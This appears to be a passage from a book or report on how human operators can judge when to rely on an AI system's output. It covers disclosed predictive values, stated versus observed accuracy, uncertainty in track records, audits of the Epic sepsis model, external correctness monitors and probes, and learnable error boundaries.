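Checking for a threat every time the less reliable detector was silent was a poor strategy under the scoring rules. The detector missed a threat in 2 of its 26 silent trials, and finding a threat earned at most 5 points. Checking could therefore add at most 0.38 points per silent trial on average, before subtracting the points lost in steering.

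Du and colleagues treat the negative predictive value as the ideal acceptance rate, so an operator should accept 92% of silences and check the other 8%. But an operator who can't tell which silences are wrong has no reason to check some and not others, so if checking is worthwhile on one silent trial, it is worthwhile on all of them.

The disclosed figures had no significant effect on how participants responded to alerts. With the less reliable detector, participants reported only 18% to 33% of alerts without checking them first, and the researchers thought they checked too much. But 11 of that detector's 24 alerts were false, and participants forfeited 5 points for each false alert they reported, so much of this checking may have been worthwhile.

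The experiment was a somewhat unfair test of the hit and correct rejection rates, because the researchers didn't disclose the base rate and participants had to estimate it from the feedback after each trial. Telling participants the base rate would show whether they struggled with the arithmetic or only lacked that number. Du and colleagues also note that people reason better with counts than with percentages, so "54 of 100 alerts are real" might work better than "54%".

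Operators who get feedback can also learn predictive values from experience. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people accepted more alerts without checking as the positive predictive value rose, and accepted the absence of an alert more often as the negative predictive value rose. In another experiment, participants who received likelihood information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those who received none. A disclosed figure should therefore matter most to new operators and to those who rarely find out whether the system was right.

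### Why earlier experiments disagreed

Du and colleagues also sorted the earlier experiments by the figure each one disclosed. In 2004 Bagheri and Jamieson had participants steer, manage fuel and monitor gauges at the same time. An automatic system corrected abnormal gauge readings but sometimes missed one. They told participants that the system's reliability was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". Both figures were hit rates. These participants showed no clear benefit in trust or performance over participants in a previous study who hadn't received this information.

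Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, disclosed a predictive value instead. Participants used an identification device to help them tell friendly soldiers from enemies. When the device labelled a soldier friendly, it was always right, but a soldier it labelled "unknown" could be friendly, hostile or neutral. Half of the participants were told the predictive value of an "unknown" label to help them interpret it, and this improved their trust and reliance.

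Knowing the system's overall accuracy also helped in a 2016 experiment by Walliser and colleagues, in which participants worked with four drones that classified targets as friend or enemy. Participants who knew how often the system was right used it more appropriately and performed better.

Fletcher and colleagues (2017) found an exception to this pattern. They showed participants rings around simulated sonar signals to indicate how likely each one was to be a real target. The rings gave the same type of information as a predictive value, but they didn't make participants better at telling targets from noise. Presentation may be part of the reason, since Neyedli and colleagues (2011) found that people used the combat identification device more appropriately when the display combined its label and predictive value in one place. The studies also differed in their tasks and comparison groups,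 so the choice of figure can't explain all of their disagreement.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Most AI products come with an overall accuracy figure from the developer's tests, and operators then see how the AI does in practice. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) examines how people weigh the two. Online participants read descriptions of 40 real speed dates and predicted, for each, whether one person wanted to see the other again. After each prediction they saw a model's answer and could revise their own.

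The first experiment had 1,994 participants. The researchers told some that the model's accuracy in earlier tests was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and gave others no figure. The figures were true, because the researchers had built four models and tested them on 500 cases. They then picked 40 dates on which all four models gave the same answers. Halfway through, participants learned their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

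Before this feedback, participants followed the models with a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% more often than the others. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% had about the same effect as no figure. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often participants who first disagreed with the model switched to its answer. After the feedback, it explained 1.4%.

Two further experiments varied the observed accuracy. When participants saw the model get 55% right, it no longer mattered whether its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. The difference between 50% and 90% still had an effect. When they saw the model get 100% right, the stated accuracy still mattered. Participants also followed the model more when its observed accuracy was higher, whatever its stated accuracy.

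Participants who had read that the model was 95% accurate agreed with it more often after observing only 80% accuracy. Yin and colleagues suggest that people were comparing the model with themselves. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched its accuracy in the first half, so most had just learned that the model was better than they were. The decision rule calls for this comparison, and the researchers recommend letting people test themselves on a task before they use an AI for it.

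Comparing the model's accuracy with their own did not always lead people to follow it more. Participants who had read that the model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 55% didn't significantly increase their reliance on it, even if they had scored below 55% themselves. The gap between the stated and observed accuracy may have offset the model's advantage. The experiments measured how often people followed the model, not whether their final answers improved.

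Without an accuracy figure, people tend to judge a model by whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, used the same dating task and varied how often the model agreed with participants on questions they felt sure about. Participants relied more on the model when it agreed with them more often. When the researchers disclosed the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 tasks, reliance depended mostly on that figure. A track record can therefore correct people's tendency to favour a model that makes the same mistakes they do. Lu and Yin caution that people may then ignore useful evidence in the pattern of agreement.

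### When a stated accuracy has no effect

*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether people ignore accuracy figures because they don't understand them. The 281 participants decided whether to approve ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. One group saw only the advice. A second also read that the AI was 75% accurate. A third read the figure with a comparison: about as accurate as a five-day weather forecast, as effective as the AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid, or as punctual as French trains.

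| Information with the advice | Average accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| "75% accurate" | 55% |
| "75% accurate" and a comparison | 48% |

The AI was right on seven of the ten applications, so participants in every group would have done better by always copying it. Neither the figure nor the comparisons significantly changed how often they followed its advice. Participants who knew the subject of the comparison well felt they understood the system better, but didn't make better use of it. A follow-up with 248 people found no difference between the three comparisons.

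The researchers suspect that participants overestimated their own accuracy. In a pilot, people who worked without the AI got only 43% of the applications right, but participants in the main experiment got no feedback on how well they were doing. Someone who believes they are right 80% of the time has no reason to follow an AI that is right 75% of the time. The comparisons may have made matters worse by drawing attention to the AI's errors but not to the participants' own.

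These results fit those of Yin and colleagues, who also found that stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% had no effect before feedback. People who see no figure may already assume an accuracy in that range.

### Accuracy when the operator and the AI disagree

Overall accuracy also overstates how often an AI is right when it disagrees with the operator. The fracture AI, for example, was right in 89% of cases overall but in only 59% of the cases where it disagreed.

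This matters for a result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 27 master's students to infer the missing panel in visual puzzles and told them that the AI's historical accuracy was about 76%. Participants were right 37% of the time before seeing the AI's answer and 49.8% afterwards. An explanation of the answer raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

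The 76% figure was a rough summary of two models and described neither, so it is weak evidence that participants gave up most of the AI's advantage. One model had an accuracy of 87.9% on a standard set of test puzzles, and the other had solved 10 of 16. Each participant worked with one model in the first half and the other in the second.

The detailed analysis also covers an unusual set of cases, 206 trials in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The published percentages imply that the AI was right on 108 of these, or 52%. Participants' final answers were right about half the time on the same trials, so always copying the AI would hardly have improved their results there. They lacked a way to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and a single historical accuracy figure can't provide that.

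An organisation that records the operator's first answer could report how often the AI was right when the two disagreed. This figure would reflect how much the operator's errors overlap with the AI's, which overall accuracy does not. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds that, in teams whose evidence overlaps, a more capable AI can make the team less accurate.

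### How many cases a record needs

A track record, like a calibration test, is less certain the fewer cases it contains. If an AI was right on a share p of n past cases, a common formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with this result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z at 1.96, ranges calculated this way contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time. An AI that was right on 16 of 20 cases could plausibly have a true accuracy from 58% to 92%. If it was right on 800 of 1,000, the range is 77% to 82%. The observed accuracy is 80% in both records, but only the larger one is enough to show that the AI is better than an operator who is right 75% of the time. Halving the width of the range takes roughly four times as many cases.

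In the first dating experiment, participants observed 80% accuracy over 20 dates (16 correct). The stated accuracies came from 500 cases, so if all the dates had been a random sample of the same population, the 20 new ones should barely have changed participants' estimates. Adding 16 out of 20 to a record of 450 out of 500 lowers it from 90% to 89.6%, but participants gave the small sample much more weight than that.

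Their reaction would make sense if they suspected that the new cases differed from the old ones. A model with a true accuracy of 95% gets 16 or fewer out of 20 right less than 2% of the time, so the 95% group had some reason for suspicion. The same result would not be unusual for a model with a true accuracy of 90%. Yin and colleagues warn that people may come to distrust an accurate model because of a few early errors, and urge designers to explain how uncertain a small record is.

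Predictive values are calculated from fewer cases than overall accuracy, so they are less certain. The fracture AI's overall accuracy is 89% (range 87% to 91%), while its positive predictive value, based on 290 alerts, is 83% (range 78% to 87%). At the clinic, 1,000 scans would produce about 93 alerts, 24 of them right, and the range for positive predictive value would be 18% to 36%. Splitting the record further, for example to show accuracy on similar cases, makes the figure more relevant to the current case but less certain.

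More cases don't help if the record leaves out particular kinds of case. Lu and Yin point out that the truth may take years to emerge, as with long-term investments, or the decision itself may prevent anyone from learning it. A university can't observe how a rejected applicant would have done. A hospital has a similar problem if it orders follow-up scans only for patients whom the AI flagged. Some missed fractures will then heal unnoticed and be recorded as correct rejections, inflating both the hit rate and the negative predictive value.

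### What a record means after an update

A track record covers only one version of a model. Bernstein and colleagues describe a breast-cancer AI that gives an image a score of 3 and, after a software update, gives the same image a 2. Radiologists may not know about the update, and what they learned about the old scores may no longer apply.

Even a simple change to the AI can make the old figures wrong. Suppose the manufacturer makes the fracture AI more sensitive, so that its hit rate rises from 80% to 90% and its correct rejection rate falls from 93% to 85%. Overall accuracy at the hospital drops only from 89% to 86.5%, but the positive predictive value drops from 83% to 72% and the negative predictive value rises from 92% to 95%. Doctors should now be more sceptical of alerts and more willing to accept an all-clear, but a display that shows only overall accuracy would hardly change.

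If the hospital keeps adding new cases to the old record, the reported figure will be slow to reflect the update. After 200 more scans, the updated AI has produced 75 alerts, 54 of them right. Combined with the old alerts, these give a positive predictive value of 81%, but the updated AI's alerts alone give 72%. Counting only the new alerts removes this error, but with only 75 of them, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 81%.

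The hospital can avoid part of this trade-off by running the new version on stored scans with confirmed diagnoses before doctors use it. The new version then starts with a record of 1,000 cases. The manufacturer must not have used those scans to train the update, since a model usually does better on cases it has learned from than on new ones. The display should also give the version, the dates and the number of cases behind the percentage, so that a doctor can tell whether "83%" describes the version now in use.

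## Accuracy judged from outside against a model's judgement of itself

An alert from the fracture AI might come with two figures: the model's own confidence of 95%, and a hospital record in which 83% of past alerts were right. The argument for trusting the record more runs as follows:

- A confidence score comes from the same process as the answer, so one fault can spoil both.
- A record of checked cases doesn't depend on that process.
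- The record therefore deserves more weight.

### One fault, two errors

Suppose technicians often put a small metal marker beside a painful spot before taking an X-ray. Markers were common in the fracture X-rays used to train an AI, so it treats them as a sign of a fracture. A doubtful X-ray without a marker gets equal raw scores for "fracture" and "no fracture", which the softmax turns into 50% each. If a marker adds 3 to the "fracture" score, the probability of a fracture rises to e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95%. If the bone is healthy, the marker has caused both the wrong answer and the high confidence in it.

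Other errors do lower the confidence score. A faint or blurred fracture line gives the model little evidence either way, so its raw numbers stay close together. This is why, in practice, confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, even though the same process produces both the scores and the answers. They are least useful for catching systematic faults like the marker.

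The hospital's record includes false alarms caused by markers, regardless of how confident the model was. The record is therefore a better guide than the model's confidence score to how often alerts are right, but only the score can help rank individual alerts. A hospital can use both by checking how often the AI was right on past scans with similar scores.

How independent a record is of the AI depends on who or what produced it. An external monitor is any person, record or separate program that provides an estimate of an AI's correctness from outside the process that produces its answers. The main kinds of monitor need different data and fail in different ways.

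| Monitor | What it needs | When it reports | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit against known outcomes | Past outputs and the true answers | After the truth emerges, sometimes years later | The "true" answers are wrong, or the AI influenced them |
| Second model | Thousands of cases with true answers | With each new answer | It makes the same mistakes as the AI, or meets an unfamiliar kind of case |
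| Estimate without true answers | Old cases with true answers and new cases without | Once enough new cases arrive | It assumes the wrong kind of change in the cases |
| Classifier on internal activations | A model's internal numbers and checked answers | With each answer, or even before it | It learns something that merely accompanies correctness |

### Audits and the Epic sepsis model

Audits that measure an AI's historical accuracy can be slow and expensive. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) write in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* that in radiology, experts have to label the images by hand, so most audits cover only a small share of cases.

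Audits of a widely used hospital program show how much the choice of "true" answers matters. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American medical-records software company, released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic gave its AUROC as 0.76 to 0.83, where AUROC is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't.

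Hundreds of hospitals were using a proprietary sepsis prediction model when researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it in 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, 7% of them with sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

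Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health-policy institute, IHPI. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition closer to the one American health agencies use, and excluded scores produced after clinicians had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that "we differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis."

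Epic's figure therefore came from comparing predictions with recorded outcomes, as the Michigan figure did, and not from the model's estimate of its own accuracy. But the outcomes Epic used reflected what clinicians had noticed and treated, and the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A model can score well on such a record by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which doesn't help the doctor.

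Later audits found that performance also varied between hospitals. In a study of nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined the sepsis audits and got an average AUROC of 0.65. Epic's models for hospital readmission and end-of-life care also fell short of the company's figures. However, its model for detecting deteriorating patients scored 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 Epic had reported. A developer's figures may hold at other sites, but a buyer can't tell in advance which ones will.

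Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's 0.83 to 0.86 and higher than the old model's at every site. All four systems had adjusted the model first, so the study can't show how it performs without adjustment. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old model.

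The new model's alerts were still mostly false. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of patients with an alert developed sepsis during their stay. The result also depends on how auditors count. At Michigan the figure was 13% per patient, but sepsis followed within four hours for only 2% of the individual scores above the threshold. The per-patient figure suits someone drawing up a watch list, but a nurse deciding whether to act immediately needs the per-score figure.

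The 2026 audit counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert can prompt those orders, so a false alarm could become a recorded case of sepsis. The choice of definition couldn't fully solve this problem. Wong and colleagues looked for this effect and found that recorded sepsis hadn't become more common since the new model arrived. But the old model had already been sending alerts at all four sites, so the comparison can't show how many cases doctors would have recorded without any alerts.

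### A second model trained on successes and failures

An audit measures an AI's accuracy over many cases, usually long after the decisions were made. A second model can estimate the AI's chance of being right on the current case. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, built such monitors for language models. They marked a model's answers to thousands of test questions right or wrong, then trained another language model to output "yes" when given a question and a correct answer. The probability of "yes" serves as an outside confidence score and takes about an eighth of a second to compute.

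The researchers first tested whether a model can predict its own results better than another model can. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two large models from different companies, to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

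This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, and always predicting success would have done as well as either model. In a more informative second test, the predictors could also see the answers, and Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did. Qwen gets more MMLU questions right, and the researchers concluded that knowing the subject matters more than being the model that answered.

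They also trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the combined histories of eight models, including Llama3-70B. The table compares Qwen3-8B's predictions with Llama's own confidence, measured as the probability of "yes" when Llama is asked whether its answer is correct.

| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy in predicting Llama's correctness | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
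| Llama3-70B itself | 79.8% | 0.584 | 20.0 points |
| Small model trained on eight histories | 82.2% | 0.849 | 2.5 points |

Accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, again because always predicting success already works well. The 0.265 gain in AUROC matters more to an operator, because Llama's own score was barely better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Part of this gain came from training, since nobody had trained Llama to judge its answers. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on its own history alone, its AUROC for its own answers was 0.835, against 0.867 for the version trained on all eight histories. Llama was also a weak baseline. The newer Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 0.861 for its own answers without such training, and the small monitor reached 0.877 on those answers, though its training had not included Qwen3-32B's history.

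The monitor transferred less well to new kinds of question. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it ranked answers as well as a monitor trained on that set, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895, but its calibration error was 10.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the other monitor. Recalibrating it with 5% of the checked TriviaQA answers cut the error to 3.1 points. A hospital or company that buys a monitor may need only a modest number of its own checked cases to correct the monitor's percentages, as long as the monitor still ranks answers well there.

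These monitors need graded examples of the AI's past answers. Fang and colleagues tried a different design for commercial radiology programs, whose makers don't give hospitals access to their inner workings. They trained five models to do the same task as the commercial program, detecting bleeding in the brain on CT scans. All five analyse each new scan, and the share that agree with the program indicates how far to trust its answer. Training used up to 18,370 labelled scans, though the benefit of more data levelled off after about 10,000.

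In a test of this system on 2,919 scans, the program was wrong on 9% of the scans where all five models agreed with it and 35% of the scans where at least one disagreed. A radiologist could use this disagreement to decide which scans to check more closely.

The value of these warnings depends on how common bleeding is. If 5% of patients have a bleed, the program is already right about 98% of the time when it reports none. The researchers estimated that warnings in such cases would improve accuracy by 0.41% at most, while causing false alarms on 1.4% of scans. Their estimates assume that radiologists correct every error the system flags, which the study didn't test.

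### Estimating accuracy without true answers

An organisation may want to estimate an AI's current accuracy before any correct answers are known. One method is to average the AI's own confidence scores. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) explains that if the scores are calibrated for current cases, their average equals the expected share of right answers.

In the fracture AI's test, accuracy was 95% in the high-scoring group, 85% in the middle group and 65% in the low-scoring group. Suppose another hospital runs the AI on 1,000 new scans, and 300 fall in the high group, 300 in the middle and 400 in the low. Without confirming any diagnoses, the hospital can estimate the AI's accuracy on these scans as 0.3 × 95% + 0.3 × 85% + 0.4 × 65% = 80%, down from 89% in the test.

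*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) uses a threshold instead. Its method sets the threshold so that the share of old cases scoring above it equals the AI's accuracy. The fracture AI's accuracy is 89%, so its threshold is the score that 89% of test scans exceed. The method then estimates current accuracy as the share of new scans that score above the threshold.

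Both methods rely on a given score meaning the same thing in the new cases. If markers are more common at the new hospital, the AI will make more high-scoring mistakes, so its estimated accuracy may rise while its actual accuracy falls. The methods are only partly external, since a fault in the model's scores carries over into the estimate. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier evidence that confidence-based estimates become less accurate when data change in natural ways.

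Another method reweights old cases to resemble the new ones. Suppose the fracture AI is right on 75% of scans of elderly patients and 92.5% of other scans. Elderly patients made up 20% of the test scans, which gives the overall 89%. If they make up 40% at the new hospital, its estimated accuracy there is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 92.5% = 85.5%. This calculation doesn't use the AI's confidence, but it assumes the AI is as accurate on each group as it was in the test.

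Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, as Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, point out. Suppose the fracture AI flagged 29% of scans in its test but flags only 12% at the new hospital. There are at least two possible explanations:

- Fractures may be rarer. If the hit and correct rejection rates haven't changed, a flag rate of 12% means that 6.7% of scans show a fracture, and the AI's accuracy is 92%.
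- Fractures may be harder to see, perhaps because of a different scanner. If 30% of scans still show one and the false alarm rate is the same, the AI now finds only 23% of fractures, and its accuracy is 72%.

The flag rate alone isn't enough to tell a slight improvement from a serious failure. Chen and colleagues developed a method that allows the frequency of the target and a few features of the cases to change together, but assumes that everything else keeps the same relation to them. On real datasets it reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard methods. But nobody can confirm the assumption from the new inputs alone. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that when the kind of change is unknown, the missing information has to come from an audit of new cases with true answers. In the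 example, even 30 confirmed fractures would help, because the AI should have flagged about 24 of them under the first explanation and about 7 under the second.

### Reading a model's internal activations

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers and estimates whether the model's answer is right. To build one, researchers save the activations for thousands of answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and find the weights that best separate the two groups. For a list of activations h, a common type of probe computes

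P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w holds a weight for each activation and b is a constant. The result depends on the activations, so the operator or the supplier needs access to them. Commercial products often don't provide it.

Probes are fast and need little computation. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that adds less than 0.1% to the model's computation and can produce its result before the answer is complete. A system could use that result to send doubtful questions to a stronger model.

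Probes can also do better than asking the model how sure it is. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the two for a model that forecasts events. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% were right only 70% of the time. The calibration error was 9.3 points for stated confidence and 4.4 for the probe. The probe also stayed better calibrated on questions from two new sources. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes did better than stated confidence in all three subject areas tested.

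A probe can appear to detect errors when it is detecting difficulty, because easy and hard questions produce different activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for this using activations from early in a model's reasoning, before the model had answered. Once the researcher accounted for difficulty, the activations added little when comparing attempts at different questions. They still helped separate right from wrong attempts at the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

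A probe may also detect whether the model would answer "yes" if asked whether its answer is correct. Such a probe would fail on the confident mistakes that operators most need to catch. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) tests for this by comparing right answers that the model judges wrong with wrong answers that it judges right.

Probes can also lose accuracy in new settings. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a source document doesn't support. Overall, 35% of the answers contained such statements, and the probes were well calibrated at that rate. On tasks with different rates, the calibration error reached 12 points.

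The researchers gave the document and the answer to a separate "observer" model, and these probes read that model's activations rather than those of the model that wrote the answer. The probes' AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89, compared with 0.42 to 0.73 when the researchers asked the same observers whether the answer was supported. An organisation can therefore use this kind of probe to check a closed commercial model's answers by running an open model beside it.

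### Whether models have private knowledge of their own correctness

If an outside observer can predict a model's errors as well as the model can, an outside estimate can replace the model's own confidence with little loss. But a model might have useful information that no outsider can obtain. Researchers call this idea the privileged access hypothesis, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews the evidence for and against it.

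The standard test is to train two models on the same facts about the first one's behaviour. If the first has information about itself that the second lacks, it should predict its own behaviour better than the second does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues that found this advantage for predictions about hypothetical situations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer, and each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself.

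Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied 12 models, including some recent leading ones. They asked each model how often it would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, then measured how often it did. When they showed a model its own past results, its predictions for new situations correlated at 0.19 with its behaviour. When another model saw the same results, its predictions of the first model's behaviour correlated at 0.28. They conclude that the useful information is in the record of past results. However, the study concerns tendencies across many cases, and a model could be poor at describing its habits and still hold information about a single answer.

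The best evidence for a model's private knowledge of its own correctness comes from *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or those of another model reading the same question. Across all questions, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage.

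The models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a sign that one model would fail usually applied to the other too. The researchers suspected that this overlap had obscured a difference, so they looked only at questions that one model got right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave better predictions in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets, but they gave no advantage on mathematical questions.

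A plausible explanation for this pattern is that whether a model has retained a particular fact depends on its own training, while any capable reader can see how hard a calculation is. Consistent with this, the advantage on factual questions was absent in the first layers and grew in the later ones, where models seem to retrieve facts.

The advantage was small, however. It was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, in a version of the test that added a larger model as an outside observer. The selected questions also put the outside observer at a disadvantage, because every sign that the observer would succeed now points to the wrong prediction. An operator meets all kinds of questions, including the large majority on which models agree, and across that full range the advantage nearly disappeared.

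A model's private information about its own accuracy helps an operator only if it reaches the display. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites Miao and Ungar's finding that the pattern of activations linked to accuracy was almost unrelated to the pattern behind stated confidence. A probe can recover some of the accuracy signal that stated confidence leaves out, but researchers need a record of checked answers to train it. Private information is therefore a reason to examine the model's activations as well as its past results, but it gives little support to relying on stated confidence alone.

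### Checking the monitor

A monitor also makes mistakes, and its mistakes do the most harm when they coincide with the AI's. In the brain-scan study, the commercial program was wrong on 592 of the 2,919 scans, and all five monitoring models agreed with it on 138 of those. Fang and colleagues describe this as a failure on about 4% of all scans, but it is 23% of the program's errors.

If each of the five models had been as accurate as the commercial program and their errors had been independent, all five would have agreed with only about one in 3,000 of the program's errors. The actual share was far higher because the same images misled the program and all five models, even though the researchers had trained the models separately from it. Most of these images showed either a very small bleed or something that looked like blood, such as a calcium deposit.

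Training a second model on the AI's data can add further blind spots. If a hospital trains a second fracture detector on the X-rays from which the AI learned to rely on metal markers, the second detector will probably rely on them too and agree with the AI's false alarms. A monitor trained to predict the AI's mistakes could instead learn to treat a marker as a reason for doubt, but only if its training cases include X-rays of healthy bones with markers, labelled with the correct diagnosis.

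Errors in the diagnoses are harder to overcome. If doctors missed certain small fractures and recorded the bones as healthy, an AI trained on those records learns to miss them too. A monitor trained on the same records learns to treat the AI's misses as correct answers, and an audit that uses the records will also count them as correct.

A hospital therefore has to check the monitor against true answers that neither program influenced. It could regularly pick 100 scans at random from those the monitor has passed, and have a specialist read them without seeing either program's output. If 9% of passed scans were wrong, as in the brain-scan study, the sample would almost certainly reveal the problem. If the specialist found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. The specialist may also miss the same faint fractures, so for some of these scans the hospital would need a more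 sensitive test or a follow-up examination.

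## Boundary conditions: where an AI is known to fail

When a hospital sorts its AI's record by type of patient, it may find that the mistakes cluster in one group. Suppose this time the fracture AI makes more mistakes on children instead of elderly patients.

| Patients | Scans | AI right | AI's accuracy | Doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 800 | 760 | 95% | 85% |
| Children | 200 | 130 | 65% | 85% |
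| All | 1,000 | 890 | 89% | 85% |

A doctor who follows the AI on adults and decides alone on children gets 760 adult scans and 170 child scans right. That is 93% of all scans, compared with 89% for the AI alone and 85% for the doctor alone.

The boundary condition, or known limit, is that the patient is a child. This differs from a low average and from random error. If an AI is right on only 65% of every kind of scan, its average is low and the doctor should ignore it altogether. If the AI's 110 mistakes were random and fell evenly across both age groups, it would be right on 89% of each. A doctor who ignored it on children would then be right on 88.2% of all scans, less than the 89% from always following it.

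Compared with always following the AI, deciding alone beyond a boundary changes accuracy by

s × (a − θ),

where s is the share of cases beyond the boundary, a is the operator's accuracy on them and θ is the AI's. For the doctor this is 0.2 × (85% − 65%), or 4 points. As with a confidence score, the gain disappears if the doctor finds the same scans just as hard.

The AI's accuracy in each age group is an example of local accuracy, meaning its accuracy on past cases similar to the present one. Local accuracy also changes the estimate of who is right when the AI and the doctor disagree. Over all scans, the AI is right in 59% of disagreements. If its errors and the doctor's are independent within each age group, it is right in 77% of disagreements for adults and 25% for children.

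Estimates of an AI's accuracy are less certain for narrower groups, because there are usually fewer cases to test it on. If an AI reads 130 of 200 children's scans correctly, the plausible range for its accuracy on children is 58% to 71%, but with 13 of 20 toddlers' scans correct, the range for toddlers would be 43% to 82%.

### What makes a boundary learnable

Operators who find out whether each of an AI's answers was right can discover a boundary themselves, if it is simple enough. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2019 paper that shares its main title with the 2025 study of coloured dots. They use the term "error boundary" for the rule that separates an AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

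The participants were online workers who played a game in which objects passed along an assembly line and an AI named Marvin judged whether each was defective. A worker who accepted Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. A worker could instead press a "compute" button, which gave the correct answer but paid nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The rule for defects was random, so workers couldn't judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

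For one worker, the AI, Marvin, failed on small circles. The worker first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. Most of the worker's wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds, before the worker realised that colour didn't matter.

Workers earned more when the boundary was simple, for example when Marvin failed only on red squares rather than on both red squares and small circles. They earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

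Workers also made better choices when Marvin's failures were consistently confined to one side of the boundary. In versions where Marvin never failed within the boundary, the share of workers making the best choice rose over time to 100%, even if Marvin was sometimes right beyond it. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects beyond the boundary and 15% of the rest, and the share making the best choice stayed close to 50%.

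The payoffs may partly explain this last result. Accepting an answer with an 85% chance of being right earned only 1 cent on average, so workers had little reason to start trusting Marvin again. However, the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, so the results may overstate how well people learn boundaries.

In practice, an AI usually makes errors on both sides of a boundary. In 50 scans, a doctor would see about 10 children and 40 adults, and the AI would be wrong about three or four of the children and two of the adults. A written tally would reveal this pattern, but a busy doctor could miss it without one. The researchers suggest giving users a display that records and summarises the errors so far. A hospital that already has the test results can tell its doctors about the boundary directly.

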